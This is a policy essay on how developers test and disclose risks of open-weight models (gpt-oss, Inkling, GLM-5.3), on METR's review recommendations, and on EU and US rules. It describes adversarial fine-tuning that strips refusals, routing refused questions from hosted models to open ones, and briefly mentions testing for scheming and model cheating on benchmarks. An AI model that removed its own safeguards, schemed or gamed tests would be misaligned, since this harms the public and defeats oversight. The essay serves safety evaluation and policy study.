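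The two organisations disagree about the third request, which was for plots of how biology and hacking scores change with more computing at test time, for example through repeated attempts. OpenAI says it added plots for both fields, while METR credits it with plots for one evaluation. The paper does include plots for both fields: Wallace and colleagues show the effect of consensus on the tacit knowledge test and of two forms of repeated sampling on the hacking challenges. METR may have overlooked the hacking plots or decided that they did not meet its request. But the biology plot covers only one of OpenAI's four internal tests, and it isn't ProtocolQA, the test METR was most concerned about.

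The fourth item, best-of-N scaffolding, appears under both "implemented" and "not adopted". In this method the model produces several answers or actions, and a judge, which may be the model itself, picks the best one. OpenAI lists its use in the hacking tests as implemented and a recommendation to use it in all evaluations as not adopted. Reviewers may have made two separate recommendations, or OpenAI may have split one that it followed in part, in which case it could have counted the same advice under both headings. A category for partly adopted recommendations, like METR's, would have avoided the confusion.

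### How good the reasons for refusal were

OpenAI did not extend best-of-N to every evaluation because it had already done part of the work elsewhere and expected little gain from the rest. This reasoning is fair for hacking, where the method produced only minor gains, but less convincing for biology. Consensus had not helped on the tacit knowledge test, but that test was multiple-choice, and picking the most common letter is quite different from judging which of several written answers is best.

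Suppose a model has a 26% chance of answering each protocol question correctly. Five independent attempts would include a correct answer

$$1-(1-0.26)^5\approx 78\%$$

of the time. A perfect judge would therefore raise the score to 78%, while a judge that chose at random would leave it at 26%. The real gain would be well below the upper figure, because some questions are beyond the model however often it tries and because judges make mistakes. How far below is hard to guess without running the test. It would have been a small job, since five answers to every question in the two protocol tests comes to 800 answers. Wallace and colleagues themselves list best-of-N with a judge among the methods that could improve performance.

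OpenAI also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. It said that the test provided a unique safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The second reason explains a delay but does not answer the criticism. It still has some force, because changing criteria shortly before a release invites suspicion, whichever way they change. The first reason is weaker than it was before the review. In response to other advice, OpenAI had just added TroubleshootingBench, which it describes as similar to ProtocolQA but uncontaminated, so removing ProtocolQA would have left a smaller gap than OpenAI suggests.

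The third refusal concerned a comparison between hosted and open models. OpenAI summarises the recommendation very briefly, but the idea seems to be that an attacker could put most questions to a stronger hosted model and turn to the open one whenever the hosted model refused. If a refusal scores zero, the open model adds

$$\text{gain}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,o_i$$

where *n* is the number of questions, *r* is 1 for a question that the hosted model refuses and 0 otherwise, and *o* is the open model's score on that question.

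OpenAI replied that in its past testing the hosted models did not refuse its harmless stand-in tasks, "except Griffin", which presumably means the long-form questions written with Gryphon Scientific. On tests without refusals, every *r* is zero and the open model adds nothing, so OpenAI was right that the comparison would show little there. But the exception matters because the long-form questions are the closest to a real harmful request. If a hosted model refused 80% of them and the open model scored 70% on the refused questions, the open model would add 56 points.

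This result might not have counted against releasing gpt-oss. Qwen 3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the long-form questions, so an attacker could already have used either of them to fill the gap. But the comparison would have shown how far open models as a group undermine the refusals of hosted ones, and OpenAI could have calculated it for one test from answers it mostly had. Of OpenAI's published reasons for declining the three recommendations, this one best shows what it left unmeasured.

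### Why the adoption rate is a poor score

A company could truthfully advertise any of several adoption rates from the gpt-oss review. OpenAI acted on 50% of all recommendations, 75% of the high-urgency ones and 20% of the rest. It adopted 47% or 53% of METR's recommendations, depending on whether the item it partly addressed counts as adopted.

Very different requests also count equally in the percentages. Clarifying a paragraph about attackers takes an afternoon, but building TroubleshootingBench took many scientists. A developer that made ten clarifications but refused to build one essential test would have an adoption rate of 91%.

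A developer could raise its adoption rate by narrowing the scope of a review, because recommendations that nobody submits can't lower the rate. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days gave reviewers reason to leave out recommendations that would take longer. OpenAI's later guidelines left out mitigations, and under them METR might never have made its one suggestion about mitigations, which OpenAI did not adopt.

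Reviewers can also disagree. METR wanted more checks on ProtocolQA and training data that resembled it, while someone else, apparently another reviewer, wanted OpenAI to drop the test from its thresholds. A developer that keeps the test has to reject the second request. Rejecting bad advice is part of running a good evaluation, and an adoption rate of 100% might mean only that the reviewers asked for easy changes.

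Finally, a developer may call a recommendation implemented when the work is incomplete. OpenAI lists clearer expert baselines among its improvements, yet its model card and research paper still describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA differently. OpenAI also says it replaced an outdated virology test with the final 322-question version. The new test appears in the research paper, but the model card's results section still describes a set of 350 questions. Neither problem is serious, and OpenAI probably made the changes it describes, but readers can find these inconsistencies only by comparing the documents line by line.

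### Records in other fields

Scientific journals can show more fully what reviewers asked for. DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper about it in *Nature* that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. After the referees commented, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and clarified technical details, including its safety and the kinds of data it was trained on.

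The exchange with the referees also led DeepSeek to make a statement it might not otherwise have made. Press reports had said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain AI-generated text. Readers can't check this directly because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told the magazine that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other teams' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had no need to copy.

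*Nature* publishes such exchanges in full. The *Peer Review File* for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, contains every referee's report on each version, followed by all the authors' replies, so readers can see the requests in the reviewers' own words. For gpt-oss, readers have only OpenAI's summaries of the recommendations it acted on and the three it explained rejecting, and METR's summaries of its own six high-urgency requests.

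But referees judge a paper, and a model's safety may be a small part of it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model. Their summary of the safety tests covers benchmarks, several languages and jailbreaks, but does not mention any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o, and say that an added risk control system makes it much better. Someone who downloads the weights can leave that system out. Peer review led the team to publish the fine-tuning risk eight months after the release, but not to measure it.

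The Wallace and colleagues paper on gpt-oss went through a similar process. ICLR conducts its reviews on OpenReview, a public website, where the paper's page lets readers follow the discussion between reviewers and authors. The page isn't organised by request and outcome, so anyone who wants to know whether a reviewer prompted the new conclusion in the abstract has to search the discussion. A record organised by request would make this quick to find.

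The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, publishes its safety recommendations and their current status in a searchable database. It addresses each recommendation to a named body, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, but can't force that body to comply. The status shows whether the recommendation is open or closed and whether the NTSB considers the response acceptable. A separate status is used when the recipient solved the problem in a different but acceptable way.

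Two features of this system would have helped with gpt-oss. The NTSB decides the status of each recommendation itself, so recipients can't mark their own work as satisfactory. Recommendations can also stay open for years. OpenAI told its reviewers that it would leave estimates of attackers' costs for later, but a model card published on release day can't show whether OpenAI later made them.

The comparison has limits. The NTSB is a permanent public agency with legal powers to investigate, while METR worked by invitation under a confidentiality agreement. An aviation authority can also improve a fleet of aircraft after a recommendation appears, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can do little about copies already in circulation. The developer therefore needs to respond to most recommendations before release, although later responses can still improve the next evaluation.

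### What the record should contain

A useful record needs six fields for each recommendation: the request, its urgency, the developer's decision, the reason, the evidence and the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer should write the first two and the last, and the developer should write the rest. Here is how METR's request for scaling plots would look:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Provide plots for the biology and hacking evaluations showing how scores change with more computing at test time |
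| Urgency | High |
| Decision | Adopted |
| Reason | None published |
| Evidence | Plots of consensus on the tacit knowledge test, and of repeated sampling on hacking challenges |
| Reviewer's verdict | Implemented, with plots credited for one evaluation |

A reader would immediately see that the last two entries don't match. Before publication, METR could have corrected its count or explained why the hacking plots did not qualify. The evidence field also shows that the biology plot covers a single test, which isn't clear from the phrase "both bio and cyber evals" in OpenAI's list.

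The decision field should allow for partial adoption and for advice the developer ruled out of scope. Postponed recommendations should carry a date. Every recommendation should have a number, so that two organisations counting the same review get the same total. Recording this for 22 recommendations would take little work.

### What has to stay private

Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuning only in outline because some details would help an attacker. Refused recommendations can be more sensitive than adopted ones, because an elicitation method that the developer never tried may be what an attacker should try next. Once the weights are public, attackers could use a precise list of such methods to find gaps in the developer's test.

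This is a good reason to describe some requests in general terms, but not to omit them. An entry such as "add training data for a further laboratory skill; high urgency; not adopted" gives an attacker very little. METR's table is even less specific and gives only the type and urgency of most of its recommendations. Best-of-N scaffolding is a standard technique anyway, and few of the requests OpenAI has described would teach an attacker anything. A reviewer could decide which entries need vague wording, and a government institute could hold the full text.

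A company may reasonably keep the details of a change from its competitors, but this can leave readers with no evidence that the advice made any difference. OpenAI reports that it consulted its own researchers about the best training settings and changed them "when necessary", but it doesn't give the settings or say how many it changed. A reviewer who had seen the settings could confirm the change without revealing them, which is one reason to let the reviewer fill in the final field.

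Confidential drafts are the hardest case, because the clearest evidence that advice had an effect is often the difference between a draft and the final paper. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to such a difference. One compromise would be to follow *Nature*'s approach. Its *Peer Review File* shows what the referees said about each version and how the authors replied, and the journal allows redactions only to protect patients' confidentiality, unpublished data or third-party material. A developer and its reviewers could agree on similar grounds for redaction before the review begins, adding hazardous detail and trade secrets. The developer could then keep its drafts private, while the reviewer could still state what it had asked for and whether the final version provided it.

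## What developers publish today and what the law requires

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI described the release as part of its commitment to "raising safety standards across the ecosystem". More than a year later, few developers publish anything comparable. Google, for instance, evaluates Gemma 4 the same way it evaluates its hosted models.

Two developers went further with releases in the summer of 2026. Thinking Machines retrained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them. Z.AI withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for eleven days while selected security partners tried the model.

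### Three releases compared

The table compares these two releases with gpt-oss. "Not found" means that the step doesn't appear in the company's July 2026 post for Inkling or in the model card for GLM-5.3. The developer may still have taken the step without reporting it.

| Question | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test an adversarially fine-tuned version? | Yes, without refusals and with training in biology and hacking | Yes, without refusals; further training in biology or hacking not found | Not found |
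| Who ran those tests? | OpenAI, with SecureBio for some biology tests | Thinking Machines | Not found |
| What was the standard? | High capability, and existing open-weight models | Existing open-weight models | Not found |
| Did outsiders examine the model or method before release? | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research | Selected security partners |
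| Are recommendations and responses public? | Partly | Not found | Not found |

OpenAI's published record had gaps, but METR and others could still use it to argue about particular decisions. The developers of the two newer releases published much less that readers can check, although Inkling's developer ran the cheaper half of OpenAI's experiment.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling to test it for different kinds of harm. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

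The range is wider than in the gpt-oss review, but only one of the four organisations worked on the dangers that OpenAI's fine-tuning addressed. The company doesn't say whether FAR.AI received the version that no longer refused, which FAR.AI's testers would have needed. The external reviewers reported no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models'.

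That finding concerns marginal risk, which was also the main basis for Thinking Machines' decision. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility made harmful abilities easier to reach, and concluded that they did not. Its post contains no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

Thinking Machines argues, among other things, that defenders already face open models at or above Inkling's level. The same argument could be made for every model except the most capable one, and relying on it does not prevent small increases from accumulating. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and it plans to publish stop conditions. Until it does, nobody outside the company knows what result would have led it to keep Inkling's weights private.

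In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines also offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service. One suggested project would measure how fast safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or optimisation effort. METR asked OpenAI for a similar cost estimate, which OpenAI postponed. The maximum grant is a twentieth of the smallest budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker, so we could learn a good deal about cheap attacks from one grant, but very little about OpenAI's worst case.

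### Releasing a model in stages

Outside testing of a few selected people's choosing can miss uses that nobody thought to try. Staged release is meant to help with this by widening access gradually, while the developer can still stop. Thinking Machines describes a possible order:

1. A limited group uses the model through an API, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and vetted researchers examine its internal workings.
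3. The public uses a monitored version, which shows the developer how people try to misuse it.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

The second stage is the most informative for a release decision. Outsiders can make the kinds of changes an attacker would, but the developer can still watch them and revoke their access.

Thinking Machines stresses that a staged release need not end with publishing the weights. A stage is only a test if a bad result can prevent the next one. The company does not specify how much evidence should justify each step. It notes that long stages delay the benefits and may teach defenders about a model that newer ones have already surpassed, while short stages give defenders little time to act.

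Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how difficult the timing is. On 14 August 2026 the company announced the model and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. It wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards first, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would meanwhile use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. The weights appeared on 25 August, three days before the deadline, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze.

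Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. That is progress, though Concordia AI was not a disinterested observer, since it wrote a risk framework with Z.AI.

Z.AI announced a release date before it finished the assessments, which suggests that it expected to release the model whatever its partners found. The eleven-day delay also gave defenders very little time. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Google's security team normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Many of the affected programs may still have been unpatched when the model became available to download.

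Z.AI's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, seems to have had an even shorter delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Flash's weights were already public while the full model's were still due. Before that, people had been using Flash through public platforms under another name. By 2 September, according to noze, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the full model 94,403. Z.AI's cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.3 are for the full model, so they don't show whether Flash needed a delay. But a staged release covers only part of the risk if the most downloaded version is released on a different schedule.

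The safeguards Z.AI described depend heavily on who runs the model. The Standard lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.AI also said that only verified users would have access to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. The company can enforce this limit on its own servers, but not on downloaded weights unless the published version lacks those functions. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

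Z.AI tried to keep some control over GLM-5.3 through its licence. According to noze, the terms are almost the same as the permissive MIT licence, with one extra condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in a year. Large hosting companies are a sensible place for controls because they can see what their customers do. But the condition does not cover smaller hosts, and an attacker with a private copy has no reason to obey a licence. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence.

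### GLM-5.3 as an accidental test of GLM-5.2

Z.AI says in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that it was cautious because the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased post-training, the training a developer does after pre-training. All of GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, because the two have the same base model. The table gives Z.AI's figures for both models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model.

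| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 293 |

In the notation used earlier, GLM-5.2 is θ and GLM-5.3 is close to θ + Δθ. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3. Anyone with similar skill, data and computing power could in principle have made much the same improvement to the public model. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.2 only as released, as CAISI did for its comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, would have greatly underestimated how capable the model could become with further training.

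The company is far better equipped than most attackers, so this is weak evidence of what a hobbyist could do. Some of the gain may also come from differences in testing, because Z.AI describes its ExploitBench set-up only for GLM-5.3. Z.AI also adjusted the ExploitGym hours for each model's speed, at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, but it doesn't make clear whether the faster model could therefore produce more text within the limit. No outside tester had confirmed the scores when The Standard reported them.

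Even with these reservations, GLM-5.3 improved much more than gpt-oss did. Training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, which OpenAI blamed on the model's poor handling of long tasks and tools. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 on a much larger range of long coding tasks as well as on finding security flaws, and its score for exploiting flaws more than doubled. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI wanted the model to get better at finding flaws and did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them. These results fit OpenAI's explanation and suggest that an attacker might get further by making a model better at long tasks in general than by training it on hacking. OpenAI didn't try the first approach on gpt-oss.

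A developer can't assume that a test of an old model also covers a new one built on the same base. That depends on what the later training added. For example, OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are safety classifiers, by fine-tuning gpt-oss, according to Thinking Machines. A developer has less reason to repeat the full gpt-oss experiment for a classifier than for a model trained to work on software for hours at a time.

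Open-weight models also still trail the best closed ones at the most dangerous step, running code of their choosing on a target. In July, the American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 failed to do this on any of ExploitBench's 41 targets, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did it on an average of 20. That test, too, used the model as its developer supplied it, and the history of GLM-5.2 is a reason not to treat such a result as the limit of what a model can do.

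### The framework Z.AI helped to write

Z.AI has since endorsed much stricter advice in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, its joint document with Concordia AI. Three Z.AI staff contributed to the framework, which came out in 2026, after the GLM-5.3 release, and cites that release as an example of good practice.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, which match the release decisions described earlier: full release for green, restricted or staged release for yellow, and suspension for red. If a model turns out to be in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it, so hosting platforms and defenders have to limit the damage.

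Four factors decide the zone. Three increase exposure: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what its weights can be made to do. The fourth is how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined exposure exceeds what society can withstand, so whether a given model is acceptable could depend on whether most software has been patched at the time. The approach is sensible, but Tse and colleagues give no units for any of the factors, and two developers could apply it honestly and put the same model in different zones.

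Tse and colleagues call worst-case capability evaluations under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They say auditors of open-weight models need full access, meaning the weights and internal states as well as the model's answers. Evaluators should also consider changes other than fine-tuning, such as pruning (deleting weights), merging the model with another, and distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). Developers should retest the affected parts of a model whenever they materially change its training data, post-training methods, tools or form of release.

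The next table sets these recommendations against what Z.AI has made public about GLM-5.3.

| Recommendation | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Test adversarially fine-tuned versions | Not found in the model card |
| Give auditors full access to weights and internal states | Partners used the model in controlled settings; access to weights not found |
| Compare with existing open and closed models | Done for hacking, on the models as supplied |
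| Stage the release if risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Done, over eleven days |
| Retest after a change in post-training | Done for hacking ability; tests of safeguards not found |
| Disclose how the developer monitors extended reasoning | Reasoning levels listed; monitoring not found |

Z.AI followed the advice on release more closely than the advice on evaluation. The missing fine-tuning test matters most because the rest of the framework depends on it. The framework reserves full release of the weights for models in the green zone, and a developer can't place a model there without some evidence about its maliciously fine-tuned versions. Z.AI may have that evidence, but the model card doesn't include it. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, since the card includes technical details such as the sampling temperature for several benchmarks, the steps Z.AI took to stop the model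 cheating, and repairs to faulty test software.

Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.AI's statement of 14 August, made while the evaluations were still under way and eleven days before the weights were released. A statement of intention is weak evidence that the evaluations took place as planned, and even weaker evidence of their results. Z.AI's staff could have supplied the results.

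The framework didn't exist when GLM-5.3 was released, so it would be unfair to say the model broke its rules. The framework is also advisory and states that it doesn't offer definitive answers. Z.AI's next major release will be a better test of whether the company means to follow it. There is some reason to examine that release closely, since CAISI found that the previous model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

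On transparency, Tse and colleagues recommend model cards, technical reports, published evaluation data and peer review. They also want auditors to have full access before release. But they don't ask developers to publish the auditors' recommendations or their responses to them, so a company could follow the framework fully without publishing a record like the one for gpt-oss.

### European law

The law now requires some of this from developers of the largest models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

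Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from two of the usual duties, keeping technical documentation for regulators and informing companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, roughly one that matches the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is that capable. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk. Tse and colleagues note that developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the models are openly licensed.

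The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter contains three commitments that are directly relevant to open weights.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to match the realistic abilities of people who might misuse a model when they elicit its capabilities, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the methods. For a model that anyone can download, it is hard to see how a developer could honour this without adversarial fine-tuning. Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. Finally, they agree to publish a summary of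 their safety framework and of each model report where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, together with any available reports from the outside evaluators.

The Code also says those evaluators should be able to keep control over publishing their findings. Under such a rule, METR might not have needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss review, although the Code also respects existing confidentiality agreements.

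These commitments are close to what a good evaluation needs, but they may not have covered gpt-oss at all. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours of training. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the run used no more than about

$$2.1\times10^{6}\ \text{hours}\times 3600\ \tfrac{\text{seconds}}{\text{hour}}\times 10^{15}\ \tfrac{\text{operations}}{\text{second}}\approx 7.6\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

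Real training runs achieve well under the maximum, so the true figure was probably less than half of this, though additional reinforcement learning could raise it. Still, the open-weight model with the fullest public record of adversarial testing was probably below the threshold at which the EU presumes such testing is needed.

GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. It uses 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for every token, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 42 trillion tokens, including those from post-training. The model's licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, noze points out, because of the security review for large hosts. Z.AI might also lose the Act's exemption from the two ordinary duties because of that review.

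Someone who modifies a model can also take on duties. Tse and colleagues explain that a modifier becomes the provider of a model after significantly changing its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, this would be about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at the price assumed earlier. The biology start-up that METR worried about could spend $1 million on retraining and stay below the threshold. Judging by GLM-5.3, the amount of further training is a rough guide to how much more dangerous it makes a model.

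### American state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards that total. Additional duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Those companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. Making weights available for others to use or modify counts as a release.

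The law doesn't require a developer to use outside evaluators for a particular model. A developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested it. That would still help readers, who can't tell for most open-weight releases today whether outside testing wasn't done or they just haven't found a record of it. A developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

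Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, which the company's own summary can't establish. How much this helps with open-weight models will depend on what the framework covers. If a company never promised to test fine-tuned versions, an auditor could find it compliant even if no one had tested any.

Neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish each recommendation it receives from outside reviewers along with its response. The Code comes closest, because the AI Office can compare the evaluators' reports with the developer's own and ask about the differences, but the public sees only a summary. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but not what they advised. Audits in Illinois could produce a fuller record if both the auditor's findings and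 the company's answers become public. For now, developers decide whether to publish a record like the one for gpt-oss.

### The burden on small developers

The usual objection to such duties is that only large companies can afford them. This is a serious concern for open weights because much of their value lies in letting more than a few rich firms build AI. Imitating even the lowest-budget attacker OpenAI considered would take $1 million of computing, almost a quarter of what it cost to train gpt-oss-120b, before paying any biologists or outside reviewers. Some developers would respond by keeping their weights private or not building the model. Others might publish from a country without such rules, and the public would then lose the tests as well.

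Existing laws place few requirements on small developers. California's compute and revenue thresholds exclude nearly all of them, and the EU Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies. Tse and colleagues likewise limit their framework to models near the frontier.

The duties also differ greatly in cost. Removing a model's refusals and running standard tests costs very little compared with training the model, and Thinking Machines did both for Inkling. Publishing the reviewers' advice and the company's answers takes a few days at most. A small company can reasonably ask to be excused from a million-dollar experiment, but it has a weaker case for not saying which tests it ran.

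However, exempting developers by size can leave dangerous models untested. A small team can start from a model that someone else spent millions to train, and it may add a dangerous ability with far less computing than it takes to count under any of these laws. A better reply to the objection is to base the duty on what the finished model can do. A small developer would then face the demanding tests only if a cheap test had given a reason for them.
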